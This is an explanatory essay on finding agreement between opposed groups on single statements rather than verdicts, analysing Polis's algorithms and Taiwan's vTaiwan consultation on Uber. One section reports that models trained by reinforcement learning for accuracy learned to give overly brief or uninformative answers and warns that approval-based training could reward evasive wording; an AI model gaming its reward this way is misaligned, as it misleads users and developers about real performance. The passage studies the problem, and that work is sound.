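# Seeking Agreement Between Opposed Groups on Single Factual Statements Instead of Overall Conclusions

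## What it means to agree on statements instead of a verdict

Public bodies, expert panels and online platforms often need to know what opposing sides of a dispute can both accept. An organiser can write a conclusion and ask both sides to approve it. The organiser can instead break the subject into short statements, ask people to accept or reject each one, and keep those that win approval on both sides. On Polis, an online platform that governments have used for public consultations, people vote on short statements. Users of the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts a common position for a small group, rate a whole text.

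People can usually reach a shared conclusion by removing whatever they disagree about, but what remains may tell a reader almost nothing, even if it is true. Asking about one statement at a time might preserve more information, or it might only move the disagreement somewhere else.

### An invented example

The American dispute over the minimum wage is a current example. The federal minimum has been $7.25 an hour since 2009. Hooson (2026), in *Map compares US states' minimum wage as changes proposed*, reported in November that a bill to raise it to $25 had not yet received a committee hearing.

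In an invented example, a convenor brings together 100 people who want Congress to raise the minimum wage to $15 and 100 who do not. She first looks for one answer that both groups will approve. After some redrafting, she arrives at "Raising the minimum wage has costs and benefits", which 84% of supporters and 81% of opponents accept. Nobody could act on that sentence, because it leaves out what the costs and benefits are and how large they might be, and it would fit a proposal of $9 or $40 equally well.

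She then puts five statements to a vote, and passes a statement if more than half of each group approves it.

| Statement (invented example) | Kind | Supporters | Opponents | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The federal minimum wage has not changed since 2009. | Factual | 90% | 88% | Yes |
| A $15 minimum would raise the pay of most workers who now earn less than $15. | Factual | 93% | 66% | Yes |
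| A $15 minimum would reduce the number of low-wage jobs. | Factual | 31% | 85% | No |
| Congress should raise the minimum wage to $15. | Prescriptive | 100% | 0% | No |
| Congress should spread any increase over at least three years. | Prescriptive | 64% | 78% | Yes |

A reader learns much more from the three statements that pass than from the verdict. The proposal to raise the wage to $15 could not pass, because the convenor grouped people by their positions on it. The statement about jobs also failed, although the groups could have agreed on it.

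### The terms

Each line of the table is an *atomic statement*, a sentence that makes one assertion, which a person can accept or reject as a whole. *VeriFact* (2025), which describes a system for checking AI-written medical text against patients' records, uses much the same definition. "The minimum wage has not changed since 2009 and Congress should raise it" is not atomic, because an opponent who accepts the first half and rejects the second cannot vote on it honestly. Real questionnaires sometimes bundle even more. In 2013 the Kent A. Clark Center for Global Markets, which polls academic economists, asked in a single item about a $9 minimum wage, indexing it to inflation, and whether the costs were small enough to make the package desirable.

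An atomic statement also has to make sense alone. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), a paper on splitting texts for fact-checking, gives the usual requirement that a reader should understand each claim without further context and that the claim should keep the meaning it had in the original text. "It would take three years" doesn't meet this requirement because a reader can't tell what "it" refers to.

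A *factual statement* is one that evidence could show to be true or false, whether or not people agree on it. *Fact-opinion differentiation* (Mettler and Mondak, 2024) gives "2 + 2 = 22" as an example of a statement of fact that is wrong. A *prescriptive statement* is about what someone ought to do, such as "Congress should raise the minimum wage to $15".

A report of someone's opinion counts as a factual statement. A pollster can check whether most supporters want a gradual increase, but not whether Congress ought to provide one. *TriQua* (2026) applies the same rule in its instructions to a language model that picks out checkable facts. Under those instructions, a sentence reporting that critics found a film thrilling yields a fact about the critics. The outcome of any consultation is therefore a fact about what people approved, even when every statement they approved was a proposal or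 a feeling.

Some statements are hard to classify. *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News*, a 2018 Pew Research Center survey of 5,035 American adults, set aside two "borderline" statements, including a prediction about whether extra scrutiny of Muslim Americans would reduce terrorism. The table's statements about pay and jobs are also predictions, but they count as factual because economists can compare them with what happens when a minimum wage rises. Other statements are evaluations, which are neither factual nor prescriptive. For example, Pew's researchers classed the claim that a $15 minimum wage is "essential for the health of the U.S. economy" as an opinion, but 37% of Democrats and 17% of Republicans took it for a factual statement.

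A *verdict* is an overall conclusion on a disputed question, or approval of a whole text that answers it. An *opinion group* is a set of participants who hold similar views. Organisers can define the groups in advance, for example by party, or identify them from participants' votes, as Polis does.

*Cross-group agreement* means that most members of each opposed group approve of the same statement. This is a stricter test than an overall majority. The Program for Public Consultation's *Tying the minimum wage to inflation is favored by nearly two-thirds* reports a 2023 survey of 2,700 registered voters in which 65% favoured a $15 minimum wage. The proposal lacked cross-group agreement because 90% of Democrats favoured it but only 41% of Republicans did.

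The choice of participants can reverse such a result. In *What Do Workers Want and Need*, Schneider, Weil and Harknett (2026) surveyed 9,644 hourly workers at 67 large service companies and found that 96% of Harris voters and 77% of Trump voters backed the same $15. Some systems replace the pass mark with a *bridging score*, a number that is high only when people who otherwise disagree approve a statement. The formulas are in the account of Polis.

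### Why approval of a whole text may favour vagueness

Each specific sentence in a text gives some reader a reason to reject the text, and a drafter can remove that reason by cutting the sentence. Suppose that one reader in ten objects to any given sentence, that the objections are independent, and that readers reject a text after a single objection. Then 0.9⁵ of readers, or 59%, would accept a text of five sentences, 35% would accept one of ten, and everyone would accept a blank page. Real readers are less strict, and many also dislike an empty text. But if an unwelcome claim loses more approval than a missing one, redrafting will tend to produce fewer and softer claims.

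The same pressure could act on an AI model. In reinforcement learning, developers score many of a model's answers and adjust the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, argue that a model's answer to a controversial question should win as much approval as possible from the opposing sides while keeping their approval equal. They measured approval but did not train a model on it. A developer who did would reward any wording that neither side minds, so evasive wording could unintentionally spread through the model's answers. Training on approval would also discourage such wording somewhat, since participants who disliked an answer sometimes complained of generic talking points.

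Evidence from actual training comes from a related problem, making models more accurate. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that models often learned to minimise errors by giving answers that were too brief or uninformative. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes a model that was rewarded only for the share of its claims that were correct. That share rose by 24.7 percentage points, and the number of supported claims also rose, but some of the added facts were less relevant to the question. The new answers won only 43.5% of comparisons with the original model's answers.

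One remedy is an *informativeness requirement*, a rule that a text must contain enough specific, relevant content. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a reward of this kind, which scores detail and relevance as well as accuracy so that very short answers do not get the highest reward. All of this evidence concerns factual errors rather than disapproval from a political opponent, so it is plausible that approval rewards cause the same drift, but the evidence does not show that they do.

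Vagueness may not win approval at all. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in data from Polis and the Habermas Machine and did not find it, though they measured each text's ambiguity using AI-simulated readers.

### Three ways to lose content

*Deletion*, the simplest kind of loss, occurs when a claim is left out, as the statement about jobs was in the invented example. Whether this matters depends on the evidence for the claim, since dropping a false statement improves a text. The evidence on job losses is mixed but substantial. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *How Increasing the Federal Minimum Wage Could Affect Employment and Family Income*, an increase would raise the earnings of most low-wage workers and leave some jobless. The office adds that many studies find little or no effect on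 employment, while many others find large reductions. A reader deciding about a $15 minimum wage would want to know at least that much.

*Weakening* means replacing a claim with a vaguer or more cautious version. The convenor could have kept the jobs statement by changing it to "A $15 minimum could affect employment in some places". Both groups would probably have approved, and the sentence would be true whether employment fell or rose. Weakening is hard to detect by logic alone because the weak version usually follows from the strong one.

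The weaker version of a statement is sometimes the better one, and weakening is a loss only when the evidence would have supported the stronger claim. When the Clark Center asked its economists whether a $9 minimum wage would make it "noticeably harder" for low-skilled workers to find employment, David Cutler of Harvard replied that he accepted "a bit harder" but was unsure about "noticeably". Removing that word would have brought the statement closer to his reading of the evidence.

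A demand can be made smaller without becoming vaguer. When the Program for Public Consultation let voters write in their own figure for the minimum wage, 95% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans chose $12 or more. A $12 minimum requires less of employers than a $15 one, but they can tell just as exactly whether they are complying.

*Skewed selection* means that the remaining claims together give a lopsided picture, even if each is accurate. In the example, the three statements that passed were that the wage has stood still since 2009, that most low earners would gain from a rise, and that Congress should spread any increase over several years. Most opponents approved each one, but together they make a case for a gradual increase that leaves out its main cost. The bland verdict at least mentioned costs. Nobody voting on one statement at a time would notice the omission. Combining agreed statements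 also raises separate logical difficulties.

Deletion, weakening and skewed selection are the tests for every case that follows, whether the participants voted on sentences or on a whole text.

### The hypothesis and the first doubt about it

The hypothesis is that seeking agreement on each statement separately preserves content that would be lost in seeking agreement on a verdict. The main reason to believe this is that a dispute over one statement need not block agreement on the others. If the convenor had put all five of her statements into one text, the clash over jobs could have been enough to defeat the whole text, but because the statements were voted on separately, it defeated only one.

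Opposed groups sometimes disagree on one question about a policy but agree on another. Napolitan News Service's *Voters Disagree on Whether Minimum Wage Hike Reduces Jobs* (2026) reports a March 2026 poll of 1,000 registered voters in which the parties were far apart on employment effects but closely aligned on who should set the wage, with 57% of all voters preferring state and local governments. In a survey by Schneider and colleagues, Trump voters said on average that a full-time worker needs $24 an hour to make ends meet, and Harris voters said $25. Averages can match while individuals differ widely, so this is weaker evidence of agreement than a vote on a statement, but it is much more specific than agreement on "costs and benefits".

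The main reason for doubt is that a group can veto a disputed fact as easily as a disputed verdict. In the Napolitan poll, Republicans said by 61% to 23% that raising the minimum wage reduces the number of jobs, and Democrats said by 44% to 26% that it does not. In a cross-group vote, the claim would fail among Democrats and its denial would fail among Republicans. The final list would then contain nothing about jobs, even though jobs are much of what people argue about when they debate the minimum wage.

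People can find it harder to agree on a fact than on the policy that seems to rest on it. Among the Clark Center's economists, 34% agreed and 32% disagreed that a $9 minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs. But 47% agreed and only 11% disagreed that the increase, with indexing, would be desirable. Although these economists were not two opposed camps, and the question about desirability bundled several claims together, the result is the opposite of what one would expect from the hypothesis.

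Shearer (2025) reports in *Most Americans say Republican and Democratic voters cannot agree on basic facts* that 80% of American adults hold the view in the title. Of those, 67% say a major reason is that voters interpret the same information differently. This view is an impression of other people and can be wrong.

Mettler and Mondak analyzed a 2019 survey and found that people with stronger feelings for their own party and against the other were more likely to classify their own side's claims as fact and the other side's as opinion. Someone who mistakes an unwelcome fact for an opinion can reject it without feeling dishonest. Stray and colleagues suspect that most disputes of fact are about which sources to trust and how to interpret them. Splitting a text into smaller sentences does not resolve disagreements of that kind.

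Part of the partisan gap may come from people giving answers they don't believe. A Pew Research Center article describes a 2012 experiment in which researchers paid respondents small sums for correct answers and for admitting they did not know. The gap between the parties shrank by 80%. *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* (Dolan, 2020) describes work by the political scientist Erik Peterson and his colleagues that reached a different conclusion, that the disagreements appeared to reflect sincere beliefs. Even if the payment experiments are the better guide, a narrower gap is not the same as agreement, because a partisan who moves from a wrong answer to "don't know" helps close the gap without approving any statement.

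## Polis: voting on short statements one at a time

Polis is open-source software, begun in 2012 and now run by a non-profit, the Computational Democracy Project. Governments, journalists and activists have used it, and its best-known use is Taiwan's consultation on Uber. According to the project's *FAQ*, the largest conversation so far took place in Germany, where more than 33,000 people cast nearly two million votes on 1,000 statements.

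Participants write the statements themselves, and the software identifies the opposing groups and the statements they all tend to approve. Small choices in those two calculations can change which statements an organiser sees as common ground.

### From votes to opinion groups

An organiser writes a prompt, such as "What problems are you facing?", and usually adds a few statements so that the first participants have something to vote on. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can also write their own statements, which the software shows to other people. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues explain in *Polis* (2021) that the method needs at least dozens of people and a fairly broad prompt. They advise against leading questions like "Should we ban all guns?", so the method does not suit an organiser who wants a verdict.

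Participants cannot reply to one another. *Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026) quotes a 2016 blog post by Colin Megill, a co-founder of the Computational Democracy Project, who wrote that removing replies "gets you a matrix", a form of data that machines analyse well. In a 2022 interview he gave a different reason, which was that most people on social media only read because writing a post takes effort, whereas clicking a button takes almost none. On Polis, about ten people vote for every one who writes a statement. The Computational Democracy Project adds that trolling is harder when nobody can answer trolls directly.

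The matrix is a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agree vote is +1, a disagree vote is −1 and a pass is 0. Many cells are empty because few people vote on everything, and the software fills each gap with the average of the votes the statement received. If 30 people agreed, 10 disagreed and 10 passed, the average is (30 − 10)/50 = 0.4, and everyone who has not voted on the statement gets 0.4. The software leaves out anyone who has cast fewer than seven votes.

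Polis then reduces the table to a flat map using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which people's votes differ most. It keeps the top two directions, and people who vote alike land near each other. People who have voted only a few times would otherwise bunch in the middle, because their rows consist mostly of averages. To correct for this, the software multiplies each person's distance from the centre by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number the person voted on. This doubles the distance for someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements. Small and colleagues admit that the correction is "somewhat ad hoc".

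Polis finds opinion groups with k-means clustering, which places k centres on the map, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its members, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The software tries every number of groups from two to five and keeps the number with the best silhouette coefficient, which measures how much closer people are to their own group than to the others. The software uses no information about party, age or occupation. In the Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups*, the designers accept that there is no single right way to find groups, and that k-means is an old method that can detect only a limited range of patterns.

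### Which statements people see

A large conversation can contain 1,000 statements or more, but the Computational Democracy Project's *Moderation* puts the average at between 20 and 60 votes per person. The software therefore chooses each person's next statement by a weighted lottery, known as comment routing. The weight is

[P(agree) × (1 − P(pass)) × (1 + E) × (1 + 2^(3 − N/5))]²

P(agree) and P(pass) are the estimated shares of people who agree and who pass, and N is the number of votes so far. E is larger for statements that help place people on the map, which tend to be divisive. The last factor helps new statements get noticed. It starts at 9, falls to 2 after fifteen votes and ends up close to 1.

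The penalty for passes could work against factual statements, since people may pass on a claim they can't judge. Suppose two statements have 100 votes each and the same E. The first has 80 agrees, 15 disagrees and 5 passes. The second is more technical, with 50 agrees, 5 disagrees and 45 passes. Among people who took a side, 91% agreed with the second statement and 84% with the first. But the second has a weight of 0.08, against 0.56 for the first, so the software will show it about a seventh as often. The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* mentions an active discussion about whether people pass on expert opinion because of its technical language.

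People who vote early and never return do not see statements submitted later, so early statements collect more votes. An organiser can reduce this imbalance by closing submissions before voting ends, as the Computational Democracy Project's *Closing Commenting Early* explains.

### The score for agreement across groups

Polis's bridging score has the name *group-informed consensus*. For each opinion group, the software calculates

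(1 + agrees) / (2 + votes)

and then multiplies the results for all the groups together. Each fraction estimates the chance that a random member of the group would agree. The added 1 and 2 pull the estimate towards one half when there are few votes, so that a group with no votes at all counts as 0.5.

Suppose one group gives a statement 40 agrees in 50 votes and a smaller group gives it 6 agrees in 8. The fractions are 41/52 = 0.788 and 7/10 = 0.7, and the score is 0.788 × 0.7 = 0.55. Another statement gets 48 agrees in 50 from the first group but only 1 in 8 from the second. It has more support overall, 84% against 79%, but it scores only 0.19. The designers intended this, and they explain in the Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* that even one small group can keep a statement from scoring well if its members unite against it.

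If all 200 people in the invented minimum-wage example had voted on Polis, and the software had found the same two groups, the statement that the federal minimum wage has not changed since 2009 would score 0.78. The statement about higher pay would score 0.61, and the one about job losses 0.26. Polis has no pass mark, so the job-losses statement would still appear in the results, but near the bottom of a list sorted by this score.

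A pass counts as a vote but not as an agree, so it lowers the score exactly as much as a disagree does. An organiser who looks only at the score can't tell whether people rejected a factual claim or felt unable to judge it. The score also depends on the number of groups, which makes scores from different conversations hard to compare. A statement with 80% approval in every group scores about 0.64 if there are two groups and 0.33 if there are five.

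Remesh, a similar platform that the United Nations has used for peacebuilding in Libya, has a simpler rule. A statement's score is its lowest approval rate in any group, and the organiser usually defines the groups in advance, for example as Israelis and Palestinians. In February 2026 Blair, de Raaij and colleagues showed in *The Structure of Bridging* that the two rules can rank the same statements in opposite orders. In their example, which leaves out the added 1 and 2, one group has 70 people, the other has 30, and 60 people in total approve each of two statements.

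| Approval in the group of 70 | Approval in the group of 30 | Polis product | Remesh minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 people (60%) | 18 people (60%) | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 30 people (3/7, or 43%) | 30 people (100%) | 0.43 | 0.43 |

For a fixed total number of approvers, the product is highest when each group contributes the same *number* of approvers, and the minimum is highest when the groups approve at the same *rate*. In this example, the statement that the product ranks first lacks cross-group agreement, because most of the larger group did not approve it. Anyone using Polis to find such agreement should check each group's approval rate as well as the score. The minimum also has a weakness, since it gives approval rates of 60% and 60% the same score as 60% and 100%.

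### The objection to a single set of groups

Blair and colleagues' main criticism applies to both platforms. Each divides the participants once and measures agreement only across that division, but people can disagree along many lines. The designers of Polis acknowledge that group-informed consensus can vary significantly with the choice of groups.

In data from the 2007 French presidential election, 2,836 people could approve as many of the 12 candidates as they liked. François Bayrou, a centrist, had the highest approval rate of the five candidates that Blair and colleagues list, at 47%. Arlette Laguiller had 43%, and her supporters held less varied views than his. Yet the Polis method ranked Laguiller first and Bayrou eleventh. Blair and colleagues attribute this to the particular groups that the clustering produced. Because the score is a product across groups, one group in which hardly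 anyone approved of Bayrou would be enough to give him a low score.

They also recalculated the scores for a real Polis conversation with 371 statements. When they used the groups Polis had found, their scores matched the official ones. When they ran their own k-means clustering, which they tried to keep as close as possible to Polis's, the overall ranking was similar, but at least one statement's score changed by 0.565 on a scale from 0 to 1.

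To score statement X, their alternative splits the participants into those who approve another statement, Y, and those who don't, and measures how well X does on both sides. It repeats this for every other statement in the conversation and averages the results. In the version called *pairwise disagreement*, the measure is the number of pairs of people who both approve X but disagree about Y. If the 60 people who approve X split 30 to 30 over Y, there are 30 × 30 = 900 such pairs, and if they split 42 to 18, there are 756. For any one division, this gives the same ranking as the Polis product, so pairwise disagreement removes the reliance on a single set of groups but keeps the preference for equal numbers of approvers on each side. Blair and colleagues also tested a second version, which applies Remesh's minimum to each division.

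The new measures were also less affected by missing votes. Blair and colleagues took complete voting data from the 2002 and 2007 French elections, deleted votes, and compared each new ranking with the one from the full data. When they deleted votes at random, the Polis ranking became noticeably less accurate once fewer than half the votes remained, while both alternatives stayed close to their original rankings. When they simulated Polis's comment routing and kept few votes, the Polis ranking was negatively correlated with the full-data ranking, so candidates who should have ranked near the top tended to rank near the bottom. The median Polis dataset in PrefLib, a public library of voting data, contains only 15.5% of the possible votes.

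This probably overstates the danger for real conversations. A voter who keeps 15% of 12 votes has about two left, whereas a typical Polis participant casts dozens. Blair and colleagues also describe excluding anyone with fewer than seven votes, as Polis does. If they applied that rule here, randomly deleting votes until 15% remained would have left only about two of the 2,836 voters in the 2007 data. A test on complete votes for a hundred or more statements would be more informative. The sensitivity to the choice of groups is better established, because it also appeared in real Polis data.

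### What the format does to content

Polis statements are limited to one idea each only if someone enforces that rule, and the Computational Democracy Project advises moderators to do so. One of its examples combines a call to treat opioids as a health emergency with a call to imprison doctors who overprescribe. The Project says the moderator should reject this statement and submit the two halves separately.

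The rule works poorly when a statement's meaning depends on the connection between two ideas. For example, "I would accept a $15 minimum if small firms had five years to reach it" describes a possible compromise. A moderator who split it mechanically would get one statement in favour of $15 and another in favour of a delay, and would lose the condition that links them.

Moderators also remove duplicates so that people don't vote on the same idea twice. The Computational Democracy Project suggests that if "We need better traffic management" is already in the conversation, the moderator should reject "Traffic management has been really bad". But the first is a recommendation and the second is a judgment about current conditions. Someone could think the traffic lights work badly and still not want the city to spend money on them. If moderators treat such pairs as duplicates, the results may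 show what people want done but not what they think is wrong. The designers do say that moderators should keep both statements when their meanings really differ. The exported data also include rejected statements, so later readers can look for this kind of deletion.

The statements that do well can be specific enough for a council to act on. In 2018 an organiser used Polis to ask residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, what should change in the area, and they submitted 896 statements. Connor lists the ten with the highest ratio of agrees to disagrees. Residents agreed by 606 to 25 that the municipal utility should extend its internet service from businesses to homes, and by 509 to 23 that officials with connections to a project should abstain from voting on it. These are totals for all voters, not for each opinion group. All ten statements are demands, and only a few also make a factual claim,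 so the list is better evidence of agreement on proposals than on facts.

Connor compares these statements with ones from a later experiment, in which the Computational Democracy Project prompted Claude, Anthropic's language model, to write new statements likely to win consensus in the same conversation. One of Claude's six suggestions was that "we all want a safe, supportive, and thriving community". Bowling Green residents never voted on the six. Claude was working from its own general summary of the conversation, which explains some of the blandness, and a current model might do better than the one used in 2023. Still, the contrast fits the suspicion that drafting a text to win approval makes it vague. The residents mostly wrote down what they wanted, and their neighbours' votes then showed which demands were popular.

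The choice of score can also affect how much content reaches the top of the list. Blair and colleagues applied three scores to a Polis conversation about Seattle's $15 minimum wage, with 339 voters and 54 statements. Each score put a different statement first:

- **Polis's product:** a prediction that customers "are going to have to pay more", together with a worry that they would then go out less (59% approval).
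- **The averaged minimum:** a claim that businesses shouldn't be able to pay less than a livable wage (63%).
- **Pairwise disagreement:** a statement calling the policy "a good if imperfect start" on income inequality (72%).

The winner under the Polis score was a factual claim about a downside of the policy, which one might expect a cross-group vote to filter out. The winner under pairwise disagreement, which has the stronger theoretical case, was the vaguest of the three. This is a single conversation with sparse votes, so it doesn't show that either score generally favours such statements. All three winners also contain more than one assertion, so the votes don't show which part people approved.

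None of these scores requires a statement to be informative. A platitude that 95% of every group approves will outrank a useful statement that 75% approve, and participants have no way to mark a statement as important. Dong and colleagues found no sign that vague statements do better in Polis data, but nothing in the formula would prevent it. Blair and colleagues suggest that human moderators or a language model could give platitudes less weight. But their proposal would only reduce a platitude's influence as a dividing line when other statements are scored, so the platitude's own score could stay just as high.

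### Do unrelated statements amount to a consensus?

Rogier de la Rive Box leads a civic association in a small city near Amsterdam that tried Polis once and gave it up, partly over data protection concerns. He told Connor, whose article appeared in the *Journal of Linguistic Anthropology*, that Polis had identified a consensus among statements in his trial that were unrelated in substance. He did not think this was a consensus, which in his view people reach only by discussing a question in person. Connor argues more broadly that the designers treat consensus as a pattern that already exists in people's opinions and needs only an algorithm to find it, whereas in older theories of democracy people create consensus by arguing with each other.

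The Computational Democracy Project did not respond when Connor contacted it, but the designers' earlier writing contains a partial answer. Small and colleagues say that one of Polis's innovations is that it assumes no relationships between statements, which is part of how it maps opinion while preserving minority views. They describe the result as a map "to be fed to subsequent processes" and often use the weaker phrase "rough consensus". On this account, the connections that de la Rive Box found missing are for people to work out later. His own remedy, discussing the Polis statements in person, is close to what the designers did in Taiwan, where face-to-face meetings followed the online vote.

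That defence is reasonable, but much of the objection still holds. If both groups approve each of ten statements, nobody has approved the ten together, and some may even be inconsistent with others. Polis also doesn't record why people agreed or what they took for granted. In the invented minimum-wage vote, 78% of opponents wanted Congress to spread any increase over at least three years. They were not agreeing to an increase, but a reader who saw only a list of approved statements could easily think so. Still, the objection doesn't weaken the individual results. A vote of 509 to 23 that officials should abstain when they have a connection to a project is useful whether or not it relates to the vote on internet service.

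### Polis does not check facts

The algorithms use only the votes, not the text of the statements, so Polis works in any language. For the same reason, a false statement that every group believes will score as well as a true one.

The people running a Polis conversation have to do any checking for accuracy. The Computational Democracy Project's advice to moderators covers spam, duplicates and statements that combine several ideas, but not truth. Some organisers add their own rule, such as the Crowd Wisdom Project, which tells participants that its moderators will not let misinformation through. Bhatia and Sukthankar (2024), who tested language models as moderators for Polis, note that public submissions may lack strong evidence and that most platforms rely heavily on human moderators.

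Moderators can remove a plain falsehood, such as a wrong figure for the current minimum wage, without much controversy. But the evidence is often mixed on the factual statements that matter most in a dispute. A moderator who rejected the claim that a $15 minimum wage would reduce the number of low-wage jobs would be deciding a disputed question before anyone had voted, but if the moderator allowed it, people who mostly have not read the research would determine its place in the results.

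## The vTaiwan consultation on Uber

vTaiwan is a consultation process that volunteers built with the Taiwanese government after protesters occupied the country's parliament in 2014. The volunteers came from g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), a community of programmers and activists. In 2015 they used Polis to ask the public about UberX, Uber's service in private cars. Journalists have often told the story since, usually as an example of software finding consensus between opponents.

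Audrey Tang, a programmer who helped run vTaiwan and later became Taiwan's digital minister, described the start of the dispute in an interview on archive.tw, a site that keeps transcripts of Tang's meetings. Taxi drivers tolerated Uber while it charged more than they did. Uber then introduced UberX, whose drivers had no professional licences. According to Tang, they also had no passenger insurance and did not have to pay taxes, so they could charge less than taxis. Taxi drivers surrounded the transport ministry and demanded that the government declare UberX illegal. By August 2015 the authorities had fined Uber about $1 million, AFP reported in *Taiwan hits Uber with $1m in fines over nearly a year* (2015).

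### Facts first, then feelings

vTaiwan's discussions follow a method with four stages, each with its own question. Noema's *The Frontiers Of Digital Democracy* gives Tang's list:

- **Objective:** What do we know?
- **Reflective:** What are our reactions?
- **Interpretive:** What insights do we get?
- **Decisional:** What should we do?

According to Nesta, a British innovation foundation, vTaiwan collects facts and evidence from the public in the objective stage and uses Polis in the reflective stage. A copy of the original Polis page for the Uber consultation, *UberX 自用車載客* ("UberX rides in private cars"), links to a list of reference material that anyone could add to. The page told participants to begin each statement with 我覺得 ("I feel") and to put each feeling in its own statement. The organisers therefore set up the vote to collect reactions, though people could contribute facts to the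 reference list.

The instruction did not keep factual claims out of the vote, because 我覺得 is also an everyday way to introduce an opinion. A participant could follow it with an emotion, a claim about taxis or a demand to the government. In *Sorting a Public*, David Moats and Yu-Shan Tseng usually translate 我覺得 as "I think". Readers therefore have to judge from a statement's content whether it is factual or prescriptive.

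### The vote, and how four groups became two

Over about a month, 1,737 people cast 47,539 votes on 196 statements, an average of about 27 each. The organisers invited taxi and Uber drivers and advertised on Facebook, so the participants were volunteers, not a random sample. Small and colleagues analysed only 1,238 participants and 98 statements, after applying Polis's seven-vote minimum and removing statements the moderators had rejected. The moderators were stricter than they would be now because Polis did not yet have comment routing and they wanted to save participants' time.

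Moats and Tseng found four groups of participants on 15 July, the first official day of voting, three on 16 July and two on 17 July. This fits poorly with the popular account, in which discussion reduced four groups to two. Miller, in *Crossing Divides*, a 2019 BBC article, describes groups of taxi drivers, Uber drivers, Uber passengers and other passengers, which became two groups as people drafted more nuanced statements. But only 40 statements existed by 17 July, and the moderator had written about two-thirds of them. Moats and Tseng were also unsure what had distinguished the four groups. Small and colleagues note that the best number of groups can switch early in a conversation, when each new vote moves the map a lot, and this is a simpler explanation for the change than persuasion.

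A similar problem affects the claim that participants softened their demands to win over the other side. Nishio's *How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?* excerpts a 2016 post in which Tang says that Uber's critics first wanted Taipei to cancel the company's registration, then a week later "toned down" their demand to a crackdown on unlicensed vehicles. But in the log that Moats and Tseng translated, the moderator wrote what appears to be the milder statement on 30 June, two weeks before the harsher one. Critics did not draft the milder demand as a compromise, though they may have come to favour it.

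The two remaining groups were broadly for and against Uber. Uber published its own analysis of the votes, *uberX 載客意見徵集分析報告*. In it, 81% of people who had used the service agreed that UberX already protected passengers well enough and that letting it operate would give the public another convenient way to travel, compared with only 34% of people who had not used it.

### Two camps or a spectrum

Moats and Tseng doubt that the division into two groups described the participants well. They drew a network that linked each person to every statement that person had approved. The network placed people who had approved many of the same statements close together, without having to divide them into groups.

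Many links in the network crossed Polis's boundary between the two groups. People in the "anti-Uber" group often liked Uber's low prices and the flexible work it offered, and many seemed willing to let the company adapt to Taiwanese law. People in the "pro-Uber" group wanted insurance and compliance with local rules. Moats and Tseng suggest that the "anti-Uber" group opposed legalising Uber in its present form rather than opposing Uber altogether. Some statements fitted neither side, such as a suggestion that Uber should offer carpooling.

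Moats and Tseng give two reasons why the process may have encouraged a split. The organisers' prompt asked whether UberX needed to follow the same laws as taxi and car rental companies, which invites a yes or no answer. The software also showed participants two separate groups on a map while they were still writing. Plain praise and criticism of Uber became more common shortly after the groups merged into two, although Moats and Tseng say that nobody can know whether the display caused this.

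Their network leaves out disagree votes, as they acknowledge, and those votes may contain most of the polarisation. Small and colleagues included them and found that the main division, over attitudes to Uber, accounted for 22% of the variation in votes, and the next for 6.2%. Polis's two-dimensional map therefore captured less than 30% of the variation. Even on that map, the participants formed one continuous cloud, which the software divided into two groups.

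This makes the cross-group agreement somewhat less impressive. If the two groups are halves of a spectrum, many members of each are moderates near the boundary. Most people in both halves can agree with a statement even if the taxi drivers and Uber drivers at the two ends don't.

### What both sides accepted

The table sorts some of the best-documented shared statements by kind. The percentages come from Uber's analysis and cover everyone who voted on the statement, not each group separately. Small and colleagues report broad support across the conversation for statements on insurance, fair regulation, better taxis, waste and flexible work. Tang presented the statement on tax as one of six "joint recommendations" at a public meeting on 27 August, according to the transcript, archive.tw's *UberX consultation* (2015).

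| Shared statement | Kind | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| UberX cars should carry passenger liability insurance. | Prescriptive | 92% of 555 |
| The government should regulate transport fairly and not protect vested interests. | Prescriptive | 86% of 429 |
| Uber should pay tax in a way that convinces the Taiwanese public. | Prescriptive | – |
| The government should respond to Uber by improving the supervision and rating of taxis, so that they match Uber's quality. | Prescriptive | 95% of 233 |
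| The sharing economy can reduce waste. | Factual | 87% of 413 |
| Uber's business model can create flexible jobs. | Factual | 87% of 417 |

Although vTaiwan gathered facts before announcing a consensus, the three points that Tang and others cite most often, on insurance, tax and fair rules, are all demands rather than factual statements. The two factual statements are weak. The statement that the sharing economy "can reduce waste" would be true if it reduced waste anywhere, and few taxi drivers would have denied that part-time driving is flexible work. Both statements are also favourable to Uber, which may be why the company chose to quote them.

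Miller and many others quote the fourth statement's 95% approval, but only 233 people, about one participant in seven, voted on it. It probably appeared late, after many participants had stopped voting. The statement also assumes that Uber offered better service than taxis, a factual claim that participants could not accept or reject separately.

The organisers influenced the wording more than the popular account suggests. In an interview on archive.tw, Tang describes people typing in a statement about liability insurance, which others from very different camps then supported. According to the translated log, however, the moderator entered statements in favour of passenger insurance and of taxing Uber about two weeks before voting opened. When a participant submitted an insurance statement on 16 July, the moderator removed it, presumably as a duplicate. The moderator also entered the statement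 about fair regulation, after a participant asked the government to treat all providers equally. The votes are no less real, but the participants had help in finding these points of agreement.

Moderation could also replace a factual claim with a demand. One participant's long comment said, among other things, that Uber drivers did not have to pass the exam for taxi drivers. The moderator removed the comment and, within half an hour, added several shorter statements. The closest to that claim was "I think Uber drivers should obtain an occupational driving licence." Someone could approve this statement without accepting that Uber's drivers lacked the qualification.

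### What the shared statements left open

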